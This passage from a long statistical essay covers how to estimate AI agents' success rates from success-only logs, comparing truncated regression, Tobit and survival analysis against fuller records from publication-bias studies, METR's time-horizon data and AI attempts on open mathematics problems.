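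In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents planned routes for nine robots, with 20 starts per method. The team reached the target in all 20. A single agent reached it in 16, and so did a version that used three answers per round instead of one. The difference between 20 and 16 is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). If only the successes had been logged, each method would appear to have a perfect record, and nobody could run the significance test without knowing that each method had 20 starts.

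When scores are graded, a log of successes can also understate a team's advantage. In Samway and colleagues' study, the average reward with minimal instructions was 0.521 for a solo Sol agent and 0.618 for a Sol team whose lead waited for its workers, a gain of 0.097. Suppose a log kept only rewards above a pass mark of 0.6. If rewards were normally distributed with the spread implied by the study's confidence intervals, the logged averages would be about 0.75 and 0.80, only half the original gain. The gain shrinks because the team gets more tasks just over the pass mark, and these narrow passes lower its logged average.

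### When team size depends on the task

In an experiment the researcher chooses the team size, but in ordinary use an operator or orchestrator chooses it, often after seeing the task. Tobit and truncated regression require the chance part of the score to be unrelated to recorded characteristics such as team size. This requirement fails if large teams are assigned to tasks that are hard in ways the log doesn't record, and the estimated effect of team size then includes the effect of that difficulty.

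The bias can reverse the apparent effect of a team. Suppose a solo agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, while a team succeeds on 90% and 20%. An operator with 100 tasks of each kind gives the solo agent 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, and gives the team the other 10 easy tasks and 90 hard ones. The solo agent succeeds about 72 times and the team 27 times, although the team is better at both kinds of task. Complete records that included difficulty would let the operator compare success rates on each kind of task, but a log of only the successes doesn't show how many tasks of each kind the solo agent and the team were given.

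Researchers also tend to give large groups hard problems. *Agensh* (2026) tested a system for organizing up to 1,024 agents on the five hardest ProgramBench tasks, judged by leading models' average results. This is a sensible way to look for the limits of large organizations, but comparing its results with those of solo agents on all 200 tasks would confuse the effect of group size with the effect of task difficulty.

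Team size also depends on which model leads the team. Samway and colleagues let the lead agent decide how many workers to create. With minimal instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol created between four and five per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 created fewer than one on average. If a log pooled these teams, a comparison of team sizes would partly be a comparison of models.

To separate the effects, the researchers also fixed the number of workers at 2, 4, 8 or 16, using a Sol lead and cheaper Luna workers. When the workers helped with planning, going from 2 to 16 raised the average reward by 2.2 points. Going from 4 to 16 lowered it by 1.5 points when they wrote code and by 1.1 points when they checked code, but neither change was clearly different from zero. The effect of team size depends on what the extra agents do, so a single coefficient for team size would average over these cases.

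### Budgets and retries that depend on the outcome

Spending raises a similar problem, because a struggling agent may spend more before it gives up. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) points out that cost and outcome both result from the same run, so observational data can't show the budget's effect. Its experiment therefore assigns budget limits at random and separately assigns whether the agent knows about them.

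Even in a controlled comparison, researchers have to choose which resource to hold equal, and each choice defines a different success rate. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) compared a team with a single Claude Code agent at making software run faster. In one setting, both spent $300, and the team made the software 2.13 times as fast, while the single agent made it 1.65 times as fast. In another, both had 20 hours, and the team spent $509 while the single agent spent $200.

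The number of runs depends on the outcome by design, since an orchestrator usually stops when a run succeeds. An attempt that allows up to five independent runs, each with a 30% chance of success, succeeds 83% of the time. Every attempt that ends before the fifth run is a success, while only 30% of those that reach the fifth run succeed. A regression on the complete record would therefore show that attempts with more runs succeed less often, even though each extra run can only raise the chance of success.

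The number of runs before each success might seem to offer a way to recover the missing failures. If every run has the same chance r of success and the limit is K runs, the logged counts follow

P(n runs | success) = r(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − r)ᴷ).

An analyst can estimate r from these counts and then calculate the success rate of whole attempts as 1 − (1 − r)ᴷ. Like truncated regression, this method works if its assumption about the unseen data is true. Suppose half the tasks are impossible, r is 50% on the others, and the limit is 10 runs. Successful attempts then take about two runs on average, and the counts fit the formula perfectly, but the analyst estimates a success rate of 99.9% when the true rate is 50%.

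## Tests of success-only estimates against fuller records

Researchers can check an estimate made only from successes if they later obtain the failures, or if someone repeats the work and keeps every result. Psychologists have repeated published experiments and reported both successes and failures. METR has timed people on software tasks and counted those who failed. Neither record is a perfect test of an estimate made only from successes.

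### Journals as logs of successes

Many journals prefer statistically significant results, so studies without them often stay unpublished. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. This corresponds to a z-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) above 1.96 or below −1.96. If journals printed only significant results, they would be a success-only log with the absolute value of the z-statistic as the score and 1.96 as the threshold.

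Two methods, p-curve and z-curve, use the spread of the significant results to estimate what is missing. *How Can I Study from Below, that which Is Above?* (Sotola, 2023) explains the idea with three imaginary literatures. In the first there is no real effect, so all p-values are equally likely. In the other two, the effect is 0.30 standard deviations, with 175 participants per study in one and 580 in the other.

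| Literature | Studies with p below 0.05 | Studies with p below 0.01 | Share of significant results with p below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| Small effect, 175 participants | 50% | 27% | 54% |
| Small effect, 580 participants | 95% | 85% | 89% |

Only the last column is visible in print. If most published p-values lie just under 0.05, many other studies probably failed.

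The calculation closely resembles truncated regression. Ignoring the few significant results in the wrong direction, a published study with an expected z-statistic of δ contributes

φ(z − δ) / Φ(δ − 1.96)

to the likelihood, where the denominator is the study's power, the probability that it reaches significance. This is the truncated likelihood with σ = 1. Researchers know σ in advance because dividing an estimate by its standard error gives a statistic with a standard deviation of about 1. Corrections for publication bias therefore start from a better position than corrections to an agent log, because an operator rarely knows σ and, as with groups A and B, needs far more successes without it.

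P-curve assumes that all the studies test a single effect, δ. Z-curve allows that each study may come from a different population, so it fits a mixture of distributions to the z-statistics above 1.96 and then extends the mixture below that point. It then estimates two rates. The expected discovery rate is the share of all studies, including unpublished ones, that reach significance, and it corresponds to a group's success rate. The expected replication rate is the share of the published significant studies that would be significant again if repeated exactly.

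The expected replication rate and the expected discovery rate can differ widely. Suppose half the published results come from studies with 80% power and half from studies with 20% power. The expected replication rate is the average, 50%. But each published result represents an average of 1.25 studies at 80% power and 5 studies at 20% power. The overall average is 3.125 studies per published result, so the expected discovery rate is 1/3.125, or 32%.

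### Predicted and actual replication rates

Sotola tested z-curve on findings that other researchers had already tried to replicate in six large projects. Of 163 replications, 85 (52.15%) succeeded. Using only the original p-values, z-curve estimated an expected replication rate and an expected discovery rate, and the midpoint between them was 50.55%. Z-curve was more accurate than p-curve. Sotola had predicted that the expected replication rate would be slightly too high, because no replication repeats a study exactly, and that the expected discovery rate would be slightly too low.

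This result is encouraging for a method that uses only successes. However, the close match is an average, and the accuracy of the estimates varied when Sotola analyzed replicated and non-replicated findings separately. The software also requires at least 10 significant p-values, and users usually need many more.

A larger limitation is that the comparison tests only whether published successes happen again. Nobody counted the unpublished studies, so the expected discovery rate had no direct test. A midpoint of 50.55% could come from expected replication and discovery rates of 60% and 41%, which imply about 1.4 failures per success, or from rates of 80% and 21%, which imply about 3.7. Similarly, an operator who repeated every logged success of a group of agents would still have no count of the unlogged failures.

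### Selection models

Journals do print some non-significant results, and selection models make use of them. The analyst gives each result z a weight w(z), proportional to its chance of publication, and maximizes

L = ∏ w(zᵢ) f(zᵢ) / ∫ w(z) f(z) dz,

where f is the distribution of results before selection. If the weight is the same for every result, this is the ordinary likelihood. If it is zero for non-significant results, it is the truncated likelihood. The common three-parameter version estimates the average effect, the variation between true effects, and how much less likely a non-significant result is to appear in print.

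*The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) describes the correction to use when the analyst knows how much more likely significant results are to be published than non-significant ones. If they are five times as likely, each non-significant result should count five times. With 40 significant and 10 non-significant results in print, the 10 would count as 50, and the estimated share of significant results would fall from 80% to 40/90, or 44%.

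The ratio is rarely known. The three-parameter model can estimate it from the published results, but only by assuming a shape for f, usually normal. The few published failures help because they give some evidence about the distribution below the threshold, which a success-only log does not provide.

### Meta-analyses and preregistered replications

A meta-analysis averages the published results on one question. In *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects*, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019) compared 17 meta-analyses with replications that many laboratories ran together. The meta-analyses included more than 1,200 effect sizes and 370,000 participants. The laboratories fixed their plans in advance, so selective reporting could not inflate their results. The meta-analysis and the replication differed significantly in 12 of the 17 pairs, and on average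 the meta-analytic effect was about three times as large as the replication effect.

The version published in 2020 covers 15 effects and reports about the same ratio. Kvarven and colleagues also applied several corrections for publication bias, but the corrected estimates were still considerably larger than the replication estimates, so they concluded that the corrections do not fully work.

Lewis and colleagues replied that this argument is circular because it assumes that publication bias caused the gap. If the original studies and the replications measured different things, even a perfect correction for publication bias would leave a gap.

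They also found that, across the 15 effects, the meta-analytic and replication estimates had a correlation of 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.90). The best-fitting line predicts a replication effect of 0.14 from a meta-analytic effect of 0.4, and 0.46 from one of 0.8. The published record therefore ranked the effects fairly well but estimated their sizes poorly. Similarly, the mix of solved tasks in an agent log can give relative success rates but not absolute ones.

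### A worst case for publication bias

To find out how much of the gap between meta-analyses and replications publication bias could explain, Lewis and colleagues assumed its most extreme form, in which a significant result in the expected direction is infinitely more likely to be published than any other. The correction is then to discard all such results and average the rest. They could make this correction for 13 meta-analyses whose estimates exceeded the replication estimates. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, but 8 of the 13 corrected estimates were still larger than those from the replications.

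This makes it unlikely that missing studies account for the whole gap, assuming the published non-significant results are a fair sample of all non-significant results. If journals are more likely to publish non-significant results that just miss the threshold than those close to zero, the average of the published ones is still too high, and the true worst case is worse than estimated.

Differences in method are another possible cause. Lewis and Frank, who co-wrote the reply, had earlier tried to replicate an experiment on how people learn categories. The original effect was 1.49 standard deviations, and their first replication found 0.17. After they corrected several small departures from the original procedure, such as in how much the examples of a category varied, they found 0.71. Another original study asked non-Muslim students in Britain to imagine meeting a British Muslim. Its replication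 used Muslims as the outgroup at 34 of its 35 sites, across nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differed.

An operator who checks an estimate from a success-only log by running the agents again with full records may not be able to tell why the results differ. If the estimated success rate was 60% and the new runs gave 20%, the estimate might be wrong, or the new tasks might be harder, the budget smaller or the tools different. A cleaner test compares two analyses of the same attempts, one with the failures and one without. The worst-case method can't replace this test because it discards the successes, which would leave a success-only log empty.

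### Human times in METR's time horizon

METR's data on people permit a comparison of this cleaner sort. Its time horizon expresses what an AI agent can do in terms of human working time. In Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls with task length, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

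The data include all of the agents' failures, so each agent's success rate can be calculated directly. METR also paid software, machine-learning and cybersecurity professionals to attempt the tasks, but it calculates t as the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of their successful times only. Most of the missing times are from the longer tasks, on which 286 of 558 human attempts (51%) succeeded according to the main text, or 286 of about 460 (62%) according to an appendix. On the shortest tasks, which take seconds, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded.

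*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues that rating a task's length from successful attempts alone makes the ratings too low. HCAST is the main source of METR's longer tasks. People could drop a task that was going badly, and most had to stop after about eight hours. The notes compare a task that takes between 1 and 10 hours with one that takes between 1 and 100 hours, where every time in each range is equally likely. With an eight-hour limit, the successful times on both tasks would range evenly from 1 to 8 hours, and both would get a rating of about 4 hours. Including the failures would show the difference, because 78% of people would finish the first task and only 7% the second.

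METR's measurements suggest how large the effect could be on less extreme tasks. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that the natural logarithm of the time taken by successful attempts at the same task has a standard deviation of 0.78, so most times fall within a factor of three of the typical time. The next table assumes that times are log-normal with this spread and that everyone works until they finish or reach eight hours.

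| True median time | People who finish within 8 hours | Rating from successes alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

A task that really takes eight times as long as another would be rated less than three times as long. The actual distortion may differ, partly because METR estimated the spread from successes and partly because it doesn't rely on human times for every task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task in the current suite typically had about four human attempts, and METR used an expert's value for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded.

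### The case for dropping the failures

Kwa and colleagues said they used only successes because estimating how the chance of success on each task rises with time would have required many more human attempts. They also wanted to exclude failures that had no counterpart in AI agents. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly because they were bored or interrupted. The payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early if they expected to earn more on another task.

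One result supports this reading of the failures. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the people in the same way as for AI agents and got about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid the people to spend up to 8 hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues considered that figure artificially low. But they acknowledged that using only successes makes the task-length ratings too short and so understates what the agents can do, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half the people succeeded.

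In a note that METR published in January 2026, one of the paper's main authors repeated that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. The author added that survival analysis, which would treat a failure after X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours, would produce longer estimates of task length.

### What survival analysis assumes

Survival analysis of log-normal times is a Tobit model in which values are censored above a limit instead of below it, and each person has a separate limit. If log times have mean μ and standard deviation σ, someone who stops after c hours without finishing contributes 1 − Φ((log c − μ)/σ) to the likelihood, which is the probability of needing more than c hours.

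Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours and a third is still working when time runs out at 8 hours. The successes alone give a rating of 2.8 hours. Survival analysis with σ set to 0.78 gives 4.7 hours. If the third person had instead left after ten minutes, survival analysis would also give 2.8 hours, because almost everyone needs more than ten minutes, so leaving that early says little about how long the task takes.

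Survival analysis is accurate if people who stop would have needed as much more time, on average, as those who were still working at that point and carried on. Random interruptions, such as a fire alarm or a phone call, meet this condition, so survival analysis can handle them. They distort estimates based on successes alone, because someone who needs six hours is more likely to be interrupted before finishing than someone who needs one.

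The other reasons for stopping break the condition. Someone who leaves because the task looks long and other tasks pay better would probably have needed more time than those who stayed, so survival analysis would still underestimate the task's length. Someone without the necessary expertise might never finish, and including that failure would make the task look longer than it is for the qualified professional METR has in mind. A quick wrong guess is even harder to interpret, because the time spent on it may have little to do with the time a proper solution would take.

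METR's reasons therefore justify some exclusions much better than others. Leaving out people who lacked the expertise fits its definition of task length, but leaving out those who ran out of time, or who quit because they expected a long task, removes the slow cases. An analyst who knew why each person stopped could treat these groups differently, but METR reports that many of the reasons were unclear.

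### The effect on agents' horizons

The formula for the time horizon uses t and h only as a ratio. If every task really takes 30% longer than its rating, every agent's horizon is also 30% longer. This changes the unit of measurement but not which tasks the agents solved or their success rates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A two-hour horizon would become between 2 hours 34 minutes and 2 hours 56 minutes. This is the most direct comparison here between a success-only estimate and an analysis of the same data with failures. It shows how much the estimate depends on the failures, but it can't show which estimate is right, because the larger one also depends on why people stopped.

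The trend over time was much more stable, with the horizon's doubling time moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If one agent's horizon rose by 28% and another's by 47%, the gap between them would change by only a fifth of a doubling, whereas the paper's estimates for GPT-2 and o3 are almost 12 doublings apart. ErnestScribbler notes that stronger professionals may have worked on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time, but this could not be tested with the available data.

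Human failures matter more if the comparison counts them directly. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task length at which an agent is more reliable than METR's paid professionals. For GPT-5 this was about 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, and the measure doubled every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8. The measure still takes task lengths only from people who succeeded, and it counts everyone who quit as unable to do the task. If many of those who quit could have finished with better incentives, the agents' advantage is smaller than it appears.

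Other errors in the human times are at least as large as the one from dropped failures, and some make the times too long instead of too short. METR points out that when measurements are noisy, the tasks with the longest ratings are likely to include many overestimates. One rough correction reduced the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though with great uncertainty. The choice of people matters even more. Kwa and colleagues found that on a few issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. An operator who wants to know how long a task would take an experienced employee might therefore find METR's ratings too long, even though leaving out the failures makes them shorter.

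The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Survival analysis would help little with tasks nobody has finished, because if every attempt fails at eight hours, the task could take 10 hours or 1,000.

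## AI attempts on open mathematical problems: announced successes and the full record

In 2026, AI systems proved or disproved many open conjectures in mathematics. The companies behind them usually announced the solved problems without saying how many others the same system had tried, so the early announcements are a log of successes only. OpenAI has since published a count of the problems it had given to one model, and the research organization Epoch AI has published a record of about 200 attempts, including the failures. With Epoch AI's record, we can delete the failures, estimate the success rate from what is left, and compare the estimate with the actual rate.

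### Announcements without the failures

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem from Paul Erdős, who left more than a thousand questions. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI as saying it had evaluated the model on "a collection of Erdős problems". In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on August 1, reports results from an internal version of its model Astra. They include a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory, and new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space.

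OpenAI described the ten results as "a selection" and put the cost of the tokens needed to find them at about $2,000. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not disclose the number of failures or the total number of problems tried. A mathematics blog, Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, repeated a rumor that OpenAI tried something like 500 problems to get the ten solutions. If the rumor is true, the success rate was about 2%.

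Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, wrote that much of the public evidence suffers from severe reporting bias because "successes are announced and failures are not". He added that companies and researchers often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing cost, and how far earlier literature had already solved the problem. In November, Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, welcomed the proof but could not tell how much of Alpöge's record came from skill with AI systems and how much from better models and more computing power.

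Reporting bias does not make any of these proofs less valid, and OpenAI supplied its ten August results with certificates in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models are dramatically changing how people do mathematical research. He could judge that from the successes alone, but the missing failures matter for estimating how likely the same system is to solve the next problem.

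The August announcement is also a poor starting point for the statistical methods. It gives the total cost of the ten solutions but not the cost of each, so a truncated regression cannot be fitted. Each problem appears only once, so there are no repeated successes to count. Truncated regression also assumes that the log contains every success, but the ten are a selection, so other successes may be missing along with the failures.

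### OpenAI's count of problems tried

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on the number of problems attempted and estimates of the computing power used. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported that about 4,000 problems were attempted. OpenAI therefore released manuscripts on about 9% of the problems attempted.

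Even so, the rate depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate to about 6% of the problems tried. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results at the time, or about 4% of the problems tried. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, too few to change the rate much.

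The budget also varied between results. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for one of the most important results, which shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues infer that this result needed far more computation. A single rate for the whole release therefore averages over at least two budgets.

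The figure also does not describe groups of agents. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues note that the average budget rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents used previously. They also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two rates can be compared only if the problems and budgets were similar.

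### Studies that counted every problem

Several research teams have fixed a list of problems in advance and reported the result for all of them. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia attempted the 700 problems listed as open in December 2025 on mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 212 answers passed Aletheia's checking step, which rejects weak answers. Mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of those and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct.

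Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one, because the statement was flawed or Aletheia misread it. Of the remaining 13, eight had solutions in the existing literature. Five seemed to be new, but three of those solved only part of the problem. The success rate is 9% for technically correct answers, 1.9% for answers to the intended question, 0.7% for new answers, and 0.3% for new and complete ones. All four rates are minimums because nobody checked the 488 answers that Aletheia had rejected.

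If an operator had logged all 63 technically correct answers as successes, 50 of the entries would have been false successes. Checking the proofs by computer would not have removed them, because a valid proof of the wrong statement passes the check. Feng and colleagues found the literature search even harder than judging correctness. At one stage they counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as experts identified earlier work.

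Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a formal proof-search agent on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the statements included variants and separate parts of the same problem. The nine resolved statements belong to seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved only four of those problems.

A much higher rate comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online. The organizers tested four AI systems on ten such problems, and seven received at least one passing solution. Counting a problem as solved if any of the four systems solves it raises this 70% rate, as does using only problems for which a person has already found a short proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company had earlier run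 an internal model on all ten problems in the project's previous set and published its attempts. Because outsiders had chosen those problems, readers could count the failures.

### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 conjectures, is the most useful record for testing the statistical methods. Bloom chose the conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026, aiming for the most interesting and difficult. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A checker accepts the proof only if it establishes exactly the given statement and adds no assumptions.

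Each system makes one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has a computer algebra system, programming tools and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It can also delegate work to subagents, so an attempt may involve a group, but the published scores do not show how much the subagents contributed. Adamczewski and Bloom report that on a related benchmark the same kind of agent was no more accurate than a basic one with minimal tools.

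A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1) resolved none. Even with a complete record, counts this small leave the success rates uncertain. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, a conventional 95% confidence interval would be 0.4% to 10% for Astra and 0% to 5% for each of the others.

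Some of the failures may be failures of formalization. Lean's mathematical library may lack standard theorems that a paper could cite, and the system then has to prove them too. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance conjecture as an extreme case. The written proof has 18 pages, and the Lean version has 1.2 million lines of code. The 3% is therefore the rate of both finding a proof and formalizing it within $300, and the rate might be higher if written proofs counted.

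If a record includes the cost of every attempt, an analyst can work out the success rate for any smaller budget. An error in the test made this calculation necessary. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and stopped counting one solution, which had cost $405. The score is 2 out of 68 at the intended budget and 3 out of 68 at the larger one. The correction is imperfect because Astra paced its work by a meter that overstated how much money was left.

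Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's configuration. The results for all attempts together are:

| Conjecture | Subject | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Coloring infinite graphs | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | Sets with distinct subset sums | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
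| 548 | Trees contained in graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Growth rates for bipartite graphs | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | | 0 of 179 | |

The last row combines 172 attempts on 56 conjectures, which Astra tried two to five times each, with single attempts on the other seven. Of the 199 total attempts, 14 succeeded. The total excludes attempts ended by infrastructure failures, so it is too low if every attempt that was started counts.

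The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, so about 98% of the money went to failures. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for its ten August solutions covers only the successful attempts. If OpenAI spent the same share on failures, its whole search cost nearly $100,000, though the true share may be very different.

### Estimating the rate after deleting the failures

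We calculated the estimates below from the published costs. The budgets varied but were all at least $300, so we use $300 as a common limit and count more expensive solutions as failures. Ten of the 199 attempts succeeded within this limit, six on conjecture 74 and four on conjecture 126, so the true success rate is 5%.

Suppose an analyst knows only the ten solutions' costs and the $300 limit. Costs tend to be skewed, so it is reasonable to assume that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The margin of a success is ln(300/cost), which is 0.69 for a solution that cost $150. The ten margins have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.52. Under the truncated normal model, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, 0.84, corresponds to a success rate of 19%. The analyst would infer about 43 failures, but there were 189.

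The 95% likelihood interval around this estimate runs from almost 0 to 92%, which includes the true rate along with nearly every other possible rate. The likelihoods of the ten costs at success rates of 5%, 19% and 50% are within about 10% of one another.

Small changes to the data or the model move the estimate a long way:

| Data | Method | Estimated success rate within $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten successes, logarithm of cost | Truncated regression | 19% |
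| The same without the $47 solution | Truncated regression | 66% |
| Ten successes, cost in dollars | Truncated regression | 90% |
| The two successes of the official run, logarithm of cost | Truncated regression | over 99% |
| Ten successes and 189 failures, logarithm of cost | Tobit | 5% |
| Ten successes and 189 failures | Counting | 5% |

An analyst could defend modeling cost in either dollars or their logarithms, and ten observations are too few to show which is better. The official run is the cleanest part of the record, with one attempt per conjecture and a single configuration. Its two successes cost $218 and $247, so close together that the fitted curve lies almost entirely below $300. The true success rate in that run was 3%.

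A larger log of the same kind would narrow the interval without bringing the estimate closer to the truth. All ten costs come from conjectures 74 and 126, and Astra never failed on either. The 43 failures that truncated regression estimates from the costs close to $300 are failures on conjectures like these two, where there were none. The 189 real failures were on the other 66 conjectures, none of which contributed a cost to the log. If Bloom had added another thousand conjectures that Astra could not solve, the ten costs and the estimate of 19% would have stayed the same, while the true rate would have fallen below 1%. The estimate of 19% is closer to the truth than 90% only because of the problems that happened to be on this list.

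The true rate of 5% also has a weakness, because it depends on how Epoch AI divided its attempts among the conjectures. Every attempt on conjectures 74 and 126 succeeded within $300 and no other attempt did, so the rate equals the share of attempts made on those two, which was ten of 199. If Epoch AI had tried all 68 conjectures equally often with the same results, the rate would have been 2/68, or 3%, as in the official run. Because the configuration changed, the ten successes also may not all describe the same system.

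### What Tobit makes of the failures

Given the 189 failures, each recorded as costing more than $300, Tobit returns the correct 5%, as counting does. It also estimates the median cost of a solution at about $3,350, the budget at which half of all attempts would succeed.

The rest of the record makes this doubtful. The average attempt cost about $1,100. If every attempt had that budget, the fitted model would predict roughly 45 successes (about 22%), but only 14 attempts succeeded. The comparison is rough because the budgets varied, but the gap is large.

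The Tobit model wrongly treats the 199 attempts as independent draws from one distribution of costs. The attempts look more like a mixture. Astra can solve two of the conjectures cheaply and three at a higher cost, but every attempt on the other 63 has failed. Some of those 63 might be solvable with a budget of $5,000, and others might not be solvable with any budget. Tobit assumes that all costs above $300 follow the same normal curve as those below it.

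There is better evidence that extra money helps on at least some problems. Four of the 14 solutions cost more than $300, and they account for three of the five conjectures Astra resolved. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts. Such a study would measure the part of the curve that researchers have to assume when they use Tobit.

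### How many more conjectures Astra could solve

Repeated successes offer a way to estimate how many solvable conjectures Astra missed. For this purpose all 14 successes count, whatever they cost. Astra solved two conjectures exactly once (548 and 571) and one exactly twice (conjecture 1). Chao's lower bound for the number of solvable conjectures that it never solved is then

f₁²/(2f₂) = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2.

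This estimate is very fragile. The small-sample version of the formula gives 0.5 instead of 2, and one more success on conjecture 548 would have reduced the original bound to 0.25. Both versions also assume that Astra tried every conjecture equally often and under the same conditions, which it did not.

The bound barely narrows down how many of the other 63 conjectures Astra could solve. At these budgets, Astra might be able to solve two of them, or it might have a small chance of solving each one. An analyst with only the successes would see five solved conjectures and a suggestion of about two more, and might conclude that Astra could solve most of the list.

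Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists every conjecture in the benchmark that anyone has solved, with or without an AI system. By October 29 the list had reached 17, many of them from OpenAI's October release. At least 12 of the 63 conjectures on which Astra had failed therefore turned out to be solvable, though this doesn't show whether Astra could solve them at the same budgets. The 17 solved conjectures are a quarter of the benchmark, but that fraction is not a success rate, because people and companies outside Epoch AI have made an unknown number of attempts on the benchmark's conjectures.

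## How failed attempts disappear from deployment records

Epoch AI could count Astra's failures because it started every attempt itself from a fixed list of conjectures. Deployment, meaning ordinary use by customers and developers, usually has no such list. Users start the attempts, and the records kept of each attempt depend on the software, the user and whoever later compiles the data.

The methods in the earlier sections need a threshold for success that is fixed, or at least known for each attempt. They also need tasks from a known population. When an attempt stops early, the reason for stopping must be unrelated to how the attempt would have ended. Each way of losing a record threatens at least one of these assumptions:

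| What happens | Assumption that breaks | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user expects failure and never starts | Known population of tasks | Right for the tasks tried, too high for all tasks |
| The user abandons the attempt | Stopping unrelated to the outcome | Too high |
| The attempt reaches a preset budget | None, if the log keeps the stop and the budget | Right if the stop counts as a failure |
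| The attempt crashes | Stopping unrelated to the outcome, unless the crash was pure chance | Usually too high |
| A retry overwrites the earlier record | Fixed threshold, because some tasks get several budgets | Too high for a single attempt |
| The system discards a subagent's transcript | Known population, for runs instead of tasks | Right for the group, unknown for its members |
| Someone filters the data before release | Fixed threshold or known population, depending on the filter | Too high or too low |

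### Tasks that never reach the agents

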